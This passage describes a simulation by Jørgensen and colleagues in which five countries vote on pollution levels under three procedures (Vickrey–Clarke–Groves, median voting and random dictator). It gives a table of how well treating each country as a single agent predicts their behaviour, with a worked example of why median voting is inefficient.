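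Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world's total. Each country sets its pollution level by voting. The researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted to pollute, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent with a utility function like a citizen's. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution levels would stay the same.

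Three procedures were tried. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, voters pay for the effect of their votes on everyone else, which gives them a reason to vote honestly and leads to the highest total utility. In median voting, the middle proposal wins. In the third, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting procedure | Average error with countries as agents | Average error of the baseline | Improvement |
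|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The simulation carries out the result of every vote, so enforcement is perfect under all three procedures. But the countries differ greatly in how much they resemble single agents, so what is enforced matters as much as how reliably it is enforced.

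The median result also shows that a group can act much like one agent without being efficient. Suppose three citizens would ideally set pollution at 1, 2 and 9, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and their ideal. The median is 2, but the total loss is smallest at the average, 4. If the citizens could compensate one another, all three could gain by moving from 2 to 4. A country that votes by median misses this gain, yet a single utility function predicts its behaviour almost as well as it predicts the behaviour of a country that minimizes the total loss.

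The random dictator is harder to interpret because each citizen who wins the draw maximizes their own utility. The country therefore follows a utility function on every occasion, but not the same one each time. Part of the error comes from chance in which citizen is drawn, which also explains why the baseline does so badly. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. They gave the countries utility functions of the same form as the citizens', which may have made it easier to treat a country as an agent than it would be with real voters.
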